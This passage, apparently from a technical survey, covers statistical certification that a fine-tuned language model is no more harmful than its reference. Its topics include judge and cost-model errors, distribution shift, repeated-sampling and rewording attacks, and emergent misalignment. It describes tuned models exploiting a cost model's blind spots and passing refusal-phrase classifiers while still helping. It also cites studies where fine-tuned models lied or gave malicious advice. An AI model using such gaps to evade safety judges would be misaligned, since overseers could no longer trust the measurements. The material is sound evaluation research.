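| The upper limit is within the tolerance (exact) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| The upper limit is within the tolerance (Hoeffding) | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Approving a model because testing found no significant decline is worse than ignoring uncertainty. This rule gets worse with more categories, because the usual correction for multiple comparisons makes each decline harder to detect.

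A certificate does not need such a correction, because the model must pass the test in every category. If the model exceeds the limit in one category, the procedure can approve it only if that category's test wrongly passes it. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, regardless of the number of categories.

Extra categories make it harder for a good model to pass. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten categories and the results are independent, it passes all ten about 11% of the time. To raise the chance of passing all ten to 80%, with a half-point margin and $d$ at 3%, the developer would need about 16,000 prompts per category instead of 7,400, or 160,000 in all.

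### Harms too rare to show up in a test

Some harms are so rare that a test may contain no examples of them. If a model's harm rate is $h$, the chance of seeing no harmful response to $n$ independent prompts is $(1-h)^n$. This falls to 5% when $h$ is about $3/n$, so if a test finds no harmful responses, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to existing safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a model that gives no harmful responses to them has a harm rate below 0.57%, with the same confidence.

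The same rule also bounds the harm difference, which can't exceed the share of prompts on which only the tuned model is harmful. If there are no such cases among $n$ prompts, the difference is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For a margin of 0.01 percentage points, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts with no such case. A tuned model exactly as harmful as the reference could easily fail this test. If both models have a harm rate of 0.01% and their failures are independent, the tuned model would give about three harmful responses in 30,000 prompts and have a 5% chance of giving none. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need roughly 120,000 prompts and a test that allows for a few harmful responses.

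Kaur also asks how well a perfect score distinguishes between two possible harm rates. A model that responds harmfully 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts, and a model half as harmful has a 77% chance, so a perfect score is only weak evidence for the lower rate. It is much stronger evidence when harm is more common. For example, a perfect score is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

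One way around this is to use attacks that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as no harmful responses to about 4,400 ordinary prompts, assuming a harm rate of 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for a safe one. But such a campaign doesn't measure how often harm occurs on a given distribution of prompts, so it can only supplement a certificate about the harm difference.

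### New responses instead of old records

In most earlier work on safe policy improvement, researchers could not run the new policy before approving it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) therefore develops ways to calculate confidence limits for a new policy from records of what older policies did.

The standard technique is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. For a language model, the weight on an old response is

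$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote it and $T$ is its length in tokens. The weighted average of the old costs is an unbiased estimate of the new model's average cost, provided the old model could have written anything the new one might.

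Small differences between the two models multiply over the tokens of a response. Suppose the ratios for single tokens are independent and the average square of each is 1.02, so the two models nearly agree on every token. For a response of $T$ tokens, the average square of the whole weight is then $1.02^T$, and $n$ old responses are worth only about $n/1.02^T$ new ones. This means 7,400 old responses are worth about 140 new ones at 200 tokens, and less than one at 500 tokens.

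The same problem arises in training language models on responses from earlier versions. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with response length, which makes plain importance sampling impractical. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) reports that the weights can span several orders of magnitude on long records of agents at work, so a few samples dominate the average.

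A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that this introduces bias, which training can often tolerate. In a test for harm, though, the bias can make the new model look safer than it is. Each response is scored 0 or 1 for harm, so capping a weight can only lower the estimate, and it does so for exactly those harmful responses that the new model has made much more common.

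Developers rarely need this technique for language models, because they can have the tuned model answer the test prompts in private, where nobody acts on the answers. Every new response then has a weight of 1. The paired test on 7,400 prompts requires generating and grading 14,800 responses, and their length has no effect on the statistics.

### Reusing the test prompts

The guarantee covers only one candidate, chosen before the test. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tests 100 candidates on the same data, all slightly over the tolerance, and deploys any that passes. Testing each at the 5% level, the developer deployed a bad model in 97.5% of trials.

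Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates brought this down to 3.0%. With this correction, testing 100 candidates at 0.05% each takes about 20,500 prompts for the half-point margin, less than three times as many as for one candidate. Alternatively, the developer can rank the candidates on development data, test them in that order at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. A bad model can then pass only if the test wrongly passes the first bad model in the ranking, so the overall failure probability stays at 5%. However, one poor candidate near the top of the ranking ends the search.

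Both methods require the developer to fix the candidates in advance. If a candidate fails and the developer trains a new one on prompts similar to those that went wrong, the new candidate depends on the test prompts, so they are no longer held out. Zhang and colleagues then call for new data, unless the developer planned a valid sequence of tests beforehand. *TestPrism* similarly forbids any further search on the same tasks after a failure.

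One fairly safe way to reuse the prompts is to plan at most five attempts, test each at the 1% level, and let the developer learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. The developer would then build the same second candidate however the first one failed, and so on, so all five candidates are in effect fixed before testing starts. The total probability of wrongly passing a candidate is therefore at most 5%. This works only if nobody on the team sees individual results.

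*PACE* (2026) shows what can happen without such precautions when AI agents edit themselves and keep edits that help on a small development set. When the agent kept every edit that raised its score, 33% to 53% of those edits were not real improvements. In a second experiment, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the agent kept about 15 edits per run, and its accuracy on separate data fell below its starting level. With a stricter test, the agent kept no false improvements in the first experiment and almost no edits in the second, where its accuracy stayed at its starting level.

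### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The stricter test in *PACE* is sequential, meaning it adds up evidence as results come in and is valid whenever the developer stops. With an ordinary test such as Student's t-test, a developer who checks the result after every hundred prompts and stops at the first pass will approve too many bad models.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2025) applies a sequential method called testing by betting to changes in language models. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis under test, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if it were true. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1 and, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's actual wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The developer can therefore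 reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the wealth reaches 20, no matter how many times anyone has checked the results.

The test's hypothesis is that the distribution of some behaviour, such as toxicity, has shifted by no more than a set tolerance. A small neural network learns from earlier results how to bet on the next ones. Researchers used fine-tuning to strip the safety training from three open models, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of changes within 2,000 samples, even for the versions closest to the original. When they compared an original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

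They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. Average toxicity rose, and one of the five models became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The test flagged all five models when the tolerance was set to the small shift that different sampling settings cause.

This test is good at detecting a change in toxicity, but it can't prove that there was none. If the gambler's wealth never reaches 20, the model may be unchanged or the test may be too short. The test detects shifts in either direction, so a model that became much less toxic would also trigger it.

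To approve a model, the developer has to bet against the opposite hypothesis, that the harm difference is at least $\varepsilon$. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) sets up its bets this way round to test whether one language model answers more questions correctly than another. For harm, a simple version multiplies the gambler's wealth after each prompt by

$$1+\eta\,(\varepsilon-Z_i),$$

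where $\eta$ is a small fixed stake. If the true harm difference is $\varepsilon$ or more, this factor averages at most 1, so approving the model when wealth reaches $1/\delta$ gives a valid certificate.

With a half-point margin and a stake of one sixth, wealth grows by 0.08% on every prompt where the models agree. It grows by 17% when only the reference model is harmful and falls by 17% when only the tuned model is. If $d$ is 3% and the models are equally harmful, wealth in a typical run reaches 20 after about 7,300 prompts, close to the size of the fixed test. If the tuned model is half a point less harmful, a typical run takes about 2,400 prompts. The developer can also keep testing on new prompts after a disappointing start, as long as the model and the stake stay the same.

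### Testing for improvement under human preferences

All of these tests take the harm scores as given. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) aim for a guarantee about the true reward behind people's choices, which nobody observes directly. Their algorithm, POSTPI, takes a set of human preferences, an initial policy and a failure probability $\delta$. The chance that it returns a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most $\delta$.

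If the initial policy is the reference model and people compare responses for harm alone, this is a relative certificate with a zero margin, and it covers the harm people judged rather than a network's score for it. But Tse and colleagues have so far tested POSTPI only in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning agents. For language models, certificates still rely on a cost model or an automatic judge, and the tests above can't detect the mistakes of either.

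## When the cost model misjudges harm

A cost model or automatic judge supplies the scores in the paired test, so the certificate limits how much more often that judge flags the tuned model's responses than the reference model's. The actual difference in how often the two models' responses are harmful may be larger or smaller, and how far off it can be depends mostly on whether the judge makes the same mistakes with both models.

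### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

For now, take a careful human reading as the truth. Let $h$ be a model's true harm rate, $s$ the share of its harmful responses that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of its harmless responses that the judge flags by mistake. The judge then reports a harm rate of

$$g=s\,h+f\,(1-h)=f+(s-f)\,h .$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the measured difference is $(s-f)\Delta$, which has the right sign but is too small. A test with a zero margin stays valid, but with a positive margin, the developer must multiply the margin by $s-f$. For example, a judge with $s=0.8$ and $f=0.05$ turns a true rise of 0.6 points into a measured rise of 0.45, which would wrongly pass a test with a margin of 0.5.

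Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, works out what happens when the error rates change between two versions of a model. Applied to harm, the formula is

$$g_\theta-g_{\mathrm{ref}}=(s_{\mathrm{ref}}-f_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\Delta+h_\theta\,(s_\theta-s_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-h_\theta)(f_\theta-f_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Suppose tuning raises the true harm rate from 2% to 2.5%. The judge never flags a harmless response, but it misses 10% of the reference model's harmful responses and 30% of the tuned model's. The measured harm rate is $0.9\times2\%=1.8\%$ for the reference model and $0.7\times2.5\%=1.75\%$ for the tuned model, so harm seems to have fallen slightly.

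A larger test makes this worse, because it is more likely to detect a difference that is an artefact of the judge. If the judge's verdicts on the two models differ on 3% of prompts, this model passes a zero-margin test at the 5% level about 13% of the time with 30,000 prompts and 89% of the time with a million.

When harm is rare, a change in the judge's false-alarm rate matters even more than a change in its miss rate, because nearly all responses are harmless. In the example, the miss rate has to triple to hide half a point of harm, but a half-point fall in the false-alarm rate would hide almost as much. False alarms can be common. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of cases contained a real fault, and 63% would be correct if 5% did.

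### Noisy labels and sensitive judges

Random labelling errors are the mildest problem, since they affect both models alike and mostly shrink the measured difference between them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering many countries, randomly flipped the judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreements. The ranking of models barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

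Cost models make systematic errors. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a harmless reply to someone whose book includes a jailbreak scene. The Safe RLHF cost model scored the reply 0.80, meaning unsafe, apparently because of the topic. A tuned model that discussed such topics more openly would look more harmful even if it wasn't.

A judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the wording of the instructions shifted the measured harm rate by up to 24.2 points. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to the judge's policy flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Giving the judge identical instructions for both models removes the part of this error common to both from the comparison.

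Judges can disagree widely about the same answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to make medical models less overconfident. On the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 was. GPT-5.4-nano labeled answers unsafe more often than Sonnet did, by 54 points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash but by less than 5 for those from Grok 4.3. The measured gap between those two models would therefore change by almost 50 points depending on the judge.

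### How training exploits the cost model

Training can change the cost model's error rate. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, the reference model gives harmful help 10% of the time, and harmful help earns the highest reward. Suppose the cost model misses one in ten of these answers, so it measures a harm rate of 9%. Training with a zero margin then settles at $\lambda\approx1.40$, where the measured rate is again 9%. But the missed answers carry no penalty, so their share of all responses grows from 1% to 4%. The true harm rate rises from 10% to 13%, and the cost model now misses 31% of harmful answers instead of 10%.

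A tuned model can keep its cost scores low on new prompts even after the scores have stopped tracking harm, so testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem if the same cost model scores the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this problem from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. HC-RLHF's test has this weakness because Chittepu and colleagues used one cost model for both training and testing. Staying close to the reference model limits how much missed harm can grow, but as Wachi and colleagues point out for safety filters, it can't remove the harmful answers that the filter already let through.

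A judge's error can change even when no model is trained against that judge. Li studied coding agents, where running a program's tests gives a fairly reliable answer to compare with the judge's. The study used three judges and 20 pairs of successive agent versions on 250 tasks. The judge's error changed detectably between versions in 32 of the 60 combinations. Eight times, the judge's interval showed an improvement that the test results could not establish. The judges also accepted broken code more often when it came from more capable agents. If the same is true of harmful answers, a judge that works well on the reference model may miss more harm in a stronger successor.

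### Korean answers, judged by a classifier and by people

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) provide the most direct evidence on fine-tuning and harm. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on 291 harmful requests in each language. They used an automatic classifier, Qwen3Guard, to judge the answers.

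The share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the English share rose by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The Korean share rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean.

Native speakers then read Korean answers from the original model and one of the tuned models, without knowing which model had written each answer. Three of the readers were from outside the team. The table gives the readers' estimates and the classifier's for that tuned model, weighted to represent all 291 prompts.

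| Judged by | Rise in unsafe Korean answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 14.1 points | 10.7 to 16.8 |
| Outside reader A | 6.0 points | 2.9 to 8.9 |
| Outside reader B | 10.4 points | 4.3 to 16.2 |
| Outside reader C | 9.6 points | 5.2 to 13.9 |

All three found a real rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. One author also read answers and found no significant rise. On one set of 145 prompts, the author marked 5 of the original model's answers and 11 of the tuned model's as unsafe, while the classifier flagged 6 and 18.

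The classifier seems to have reacted partly to how the tuned model wrote. On harmless Korean prompts, it flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the tuned model's answers than of the original's. If all those extra flags were false alarms, subtracting them would reduce the rise on harmful requests from 12.7 points (averaged over the three seeds) to 7.2. This is a rough check, because the harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones and nobody read the answers.

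In a second experiment, with IBM's Granite 4.1, the share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 19.2% to 40.3% after tuning. The same author read answers to 150 random prompts and marked 83 of the original model's and 84 of the tuned model's as unsafe. Of the answers this author considered safe, the classifier flagged 5 of 67 from the original model and 23 of 66 from the tuned one. By this author's labels, the false-alarm rate had risen from 7% to 35%, enough to create a large apparent rise in harm without a real one. But the three outside readers read smaller samples, and two of them found a significant rise in harm. Nikkumbh and colleagues call a real rise likely but not established.

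In these cases the classifier probably exaggerated the harm, so the developer would at worst reject an acceptable model. The classifier could also understate harm. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 refusals from the original model to the training data, the flagged share of Korean answers fell to 6.2% in two runs. They warn that the classifier may be responding partly to explicit refusal phrases, which this training teaches. Nobody has read these answers, and a model that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway could pass such a test.

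### How far repeated measurements agree

Even with one fixed judge, safety results vary from run to run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open models Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of general instructions. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Further runs, in which Llama learned from its own answers, brought the total to 150 saved models. Each model responded to 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, and a judge decided whether it had complied.

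Fine-tuning on the original data made both models comply more often in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% or 82% of requests depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 requests. When the same model was tested five times with random sampling, results varied more for the tuned models than for the originals, enough that a lucky or unlucky run might change a researcher's conclusion.

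A model retrained with a new seed therefore needs its own test, even if the data and settings are the same. Randomness in sampling responses is less of a problem because the paired test's upper limit already accounts for it.

Repeating a measurement doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Fraser and colleagues ran their judge without random sampling, so it would make the same mistake on the same answer every time. In one case, a user asked for insults to use against a relative, and a tuned model wrote only a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge marked as compliance. High agreement between repeated verdicts, such as the 93.4% in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, shows only that a judge is consistent.

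### A separate judge and blinded readers

One precaution is to test with a judge that wasn't used to train or select the model, so that training can't have exploited that judge's particular errors. In the RePO experiments, for example, GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model used in training did. The developer should choose the judge and its instructions before seeing results, and run it on harmless prompts as well. It also helps to check whether the judge's accuracy depends on writing style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) does this by reporting miss rates separately for each style. Two judges may still miss the same harms, and only human reviewers can measure how often that happens.

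The developer picks a random subset of the test prompts and collects both models' responses to each. Readers get the responses in random order, without the model's name or the judge's verdict, and label each one using a written rule. Nikkumbh and colleagues say that the author who labeled the responses could often still guess the model from the length of the answer, which is a reason to use outside readers.

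It is tempting to save effort by reusing labels from the reference model. A classical correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimate, solves the formula for the judged rate to give

$$\hat h=\frac{\hat g-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute a confidence interval for the corrected harm rate. The labelled examples needn't resemble the test set, as long as the judge's error depends only on whether a response is truly good or bad. That assumption fails when tuning changes the error. In the worked example, correcting the tuned model's 1.75% with the reference model's $s=0.9$ gives 1.94%, still below the reference's true 2%.

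Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Li similarly found that calibrating on the old version of a coding agent raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. People therefore have to label responses from both models.

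### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. For prompt $i$, let $Z_i$ now be the harm difference according to people, which is 1 if only the tuned model's response is harmful, −1 if only the reference's is, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat Z_i$ be the same difference according to the judge. People and the judge both label $m$ randomly chosen prompts, and the judge alone labels the other $n$. The true harm difference is

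$$\Delta=\mathbb E[Z]=\mathbb E[\hat Z]-\mathbb E[\hat Z-Z],$$

which is the judge's average minus its average error. Replacing each expectation with a sample average gives

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Z_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Z_j-Z_j).$$

In the worked example, the judge's average is −0.05 points and its average error is −0.55 points, so the corrected estimate averages $-0.05+0.55=0.5$ points, which is the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of estimate is unbiased for any $n$ and $m$, and the same proof works for paired differences. The proof requires only that the labelled prompts be a random sample from the same distribution as the rest, so the judge doesn't have to be accurate or make the same errors with both models.

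The two averages come from separate prompts, so their variances add up, and the upper limit for the certificate is

$$U=\hat\Delta+z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z-Z)}{m}} .$$

Automatic labels are easy to produce in bulk, so $n$ can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term depends on the number of human labels and on how often the judge is wrong. The next table shows how far the 95% upper limit is above the estimate in the worked example, assuming that only the judge labels 100,000 of the prompts and that no prompt draws harmful responses from both models.

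| Prompts that people label | Judge with correction | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 points | 1.56 points |
| 2,000 | 0.37 points | 0.78 points |
| 8,000 | 0.20 points | 0.39 points |

Using the judge roughly halves the allowance for uncertainty, as would collecting about four times as many human labels. Even so, 2,000 prompts means reading 4,000 responses. Giving the judge more prompts barely helps in the first row, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's error.

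For a half-point margin and an 80% chance of approving an equally harmful model, people would need to label about 2,700 prompts if they disagreed with the judge on 1% of them. If they disagreed on 3%, they would need about 8,000, more than the 7,400 for a test without any judge. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight $w$:

$$\hat\Delta_w=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}Z_j+w\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Z_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat Z_j\right).$$

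Setting $w=1$ gives the estimate above, and setting $w=0$ gives an estimate that doesn't use the judge. In large samples, the best weight gives an estimate at least as good as either.

The saving may be small in practice. In Li's experiments, adding a judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%. Two versions of a model mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and the judge has to be right about those.

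With few human labels, this limit can fail in the same way as Student's t. In the worked example, the judge errs on about 0.95% of prompts, so 300 labelled prompts have a 6% chance of containing no errors, which would leave the judge's average uncorrected. A more cautious method uses an exact limit on the share of prompts where the judge favours the tuned model. If people find no such prompts among 2,000, that share is below 0.18% with 97.5% confidence. The judge can be wrong about both responses to a prompt, so the developer should add twice this share, or 0.37 points, to the limit on the judge's average, and use the other 2.5% of the failure probability to calculate that limit.

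A developer can also concentrate labeling on the most informative answers, as long as the weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. In the Korean study, outside readers B and C read answers to all 53 prompts where the classifier's verdict had changed, but to only 97 of the other 238, so each of the 97 counted about two and a half times. A developer can't skip the prompts where the verdict stayed the same, because the tuned model's answers to them may include harm that the classifier misses.

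### Modelling the judge's errors directly

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a certification test for whether one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit $\alpha$, correcting for the judge's errors. The test estimates $s$ and $f$ from human labels and converts $\alpha$ to a limit on the judged failure rate, $\alpha'=f+(s-f)\alpha$. The model passes if its judged failure rate is below $\alpha'$ by enough to cover the uncertainty in all the estimates. The theorem bounds the chance of approving a bad model by the chosen significance level plus terms that vanish only as the samples grow, although Feng and colleagues describe this as a finite-sample guarantee.

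They also work out when using such a judge is better than using human labels alone, a condition that is hard to meet when harms are rare. Near a limit of 2%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones helps. If it wrongly flags 3%, the developer would do better with the human labels alone. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually approved more good models. The advantage of estimating $s$ and $f$ is that a developer who does so for both models can see whether tuning has changed the judge's errors.

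All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree about which answers are unsafe. In the Granite experiment, the author marked 55% of the original model's Korean answers as unsafe. Two outside readers, working on a third of the same prompts, marked 18% and 14%. They also found a rise in harm where the author found none, so the choice of reader could decide whether the tuned model passes. The developer has to choose the labelling rule, the readers and a way to settle disagreements before the test, because these define the harm that the certificate covers.

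## When the prompts in use differ from the prompts tested

Even if every response is graded correctly, a certificate applies only to the distribution the test prompts came from. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) use upper limits of the same kind in *Prompt Risk Control* to choose a chatbot's standing instructions, and they require test prompts drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in use. A developer can rarely ensure this, because the test prompts date from before the release and a more capable model attracts new uses.

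### Two groups of prompts

Suppose users send two groups of prompts, a common one about everyday matters and a rare one about computer security. The tuned model is 1 percentage point less harmful than the reference on the common group and 10 points more harmful on the rare one. If the rare group makes up a share $q$ of all prompts, the harm difference in percentage points is

$$\Delta(q)=-1\,(1-q)+10\,q=11q-1 .$$

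This is negative while $q$ is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, and positive above that. If 5% of the test prompts are about security, the harm difference is −0.45 points. Assuming the two models' results differ on 3% of prompts, the new model would correctly pass a paired test on 7,400 prompts with a zero margin about 72% of the time. If the share of security prompts then rises to 15% because the new model is good at security work, the harm difference becomes +0.65 points. A larger test would not have prevented this, since the model would have passed it even more often.

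A developer who can limit how far the shares will move can still guarantee a limit on the harm difference. Because $\Delta(q)$ is a straight line, its highest value over a range is at one end. If the rare group stays between 2% and 8% of prompts, the harm difference is at most −0.12 points. If the group may reach 12%, the limit rises to +0.32 points, which exceeds a margin of zero but not a margin of 0.5 points.

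Giguere and colleagues built this idea into a Seldonian test for fairness between demographic groups. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the user supplies either the exact group shares expected in deployment or a range for each. For harm, the developer would measure each group separately, combine the results using the shares at each end of the range, and require the model to pass at both ends. As with separate categories, the failure probability stays at $\delta$, because a model that breaks the constraint anywhere in the range also breaks it at one of the ends.

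Other work on fairness requires the developer to know less. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, derive guarantees that hold over a range of group shares, so the developer doesn't need to know the actual mix. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much a group guarantee can worsen under any shift of limited size, whatever its cause.

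A developer who knows the new shares exactly can reweight the old test results. When the rare group goes from 5% of prompts to 15%, each of its test results counts three times, and 7,400 prompts give about as much precision as 6,100 unweighted ones. If the group goes from 0.1% to 15%, each of its results counts 150 times, and the same 7,400 prompts give about as much precision as 320. Both estimates assume that the models differ equally often in each group. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives error bounds for this kind of reweighting and warns that large weights may call for larger samples.

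Both methods assume that the harm difference within each group stays the same. That can fail too, for instance if security questions shift from passwords to malware. Neither method covers prompts from groups that nobody tested. If such prompts make up a share $\eta$ of those in use, the worst case is that the reference model never responds harmfully to them and the tuned model always does, which gives

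$$\Delta_{\text{use}}\le(1-\eta)\,\Delta_{\text{test}}+\eta .$$

With a tested difference of −0.45 points, 1% of unfamiliar prompts is enough to allow a rise of 0.55 points.

### What separate tests cost

If the tuned model passes a test in every group, the groups' shares of prompts no longer matter, because a weighted average of harm differences that are all within the margin is also within it. But testing every group takes many prompts. The common group needs about 7,400 for a half-point margin, as before. Harmful responses may be more frequent in the security group, so suppose the models' results differ on 10% of its prompts. That group then needs about 25,000 prompts for the same margin. Only 5% of prompts in ordinary traffic are about security, so finding that many means sorting through half a million.

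Widening the margin for the rare group to 2 points reduces the number of security prompts needed to about 1,550. A model that is 10 points worse on these prompts would still almost never pass. If security prompts never exceed 15% of the total, a margin of 2 points for them and 0.5 points for the other prompts limits the overall rise to $0.85\times0.5+0.15\times2=0.725$ points.

### Users who search for harmful responses

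Someone who wants a harmful response rewords the request or asks again until the model gives one. An average over prompts doesn't account for this, because it assumes users choose prompts without regard to how the model responds.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable response to each request, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The number of attempts also changed which model looked safer, because Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but to more of them after 1,000 attempts each.

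Two models can therefore have the same harm rate but differ greatly in how well they withstand a user who keeps repeating a prompt. Suppose the reference model always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the others, while the tuned model responds harmfully to every prompt 1% of the time. The harm difference is zero. But a user who asks each question 100 times will get at least one harmful response to 1% of questions from the reference model and to about 63% from the tuned one. If the tuned model were instead the one that always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, the harm difference would still be zero, but people could share the prompts that always work.

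Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

They also show how to forecast the worst case among new prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts on which the chance of harm is at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. So if one prompt in 1,000 has a chance of harm above 10%, a batch of 5,000 will almost certainly contain one. Forecasts from 30% of the rewritten requests matched the other 70% well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts from the most extreme prompts in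 a sample. But the formula assumes that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, and a determined user can choose prompts that don't.

A developer could certify resistance to one particular automated search for jailbreaks. For each harmful request, the attack gets the same number of attempts against each model, and $Z_i$ is 1 if it succeeds only against the tuned model, −1 if only against the reference, and 0 otherwise. The usual paired test then applies. The attack has to run afresh against each model, so that neither faces jailbreaks built for the other. The certificate covers only that attack with that number of attempts, and users may have better attacks.

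### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also raise harm on prompts unrelated to the training task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

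The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. On 44 test prompts, training on bad advice in any of the eight fields produced such answers, while training on good advice in the same fields did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports data had misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively, on 168 prompts from other fields.

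It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary development. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, then compared the two versions of each on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only the two largest instruction-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse after insecure code with both random seeds. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as response length.

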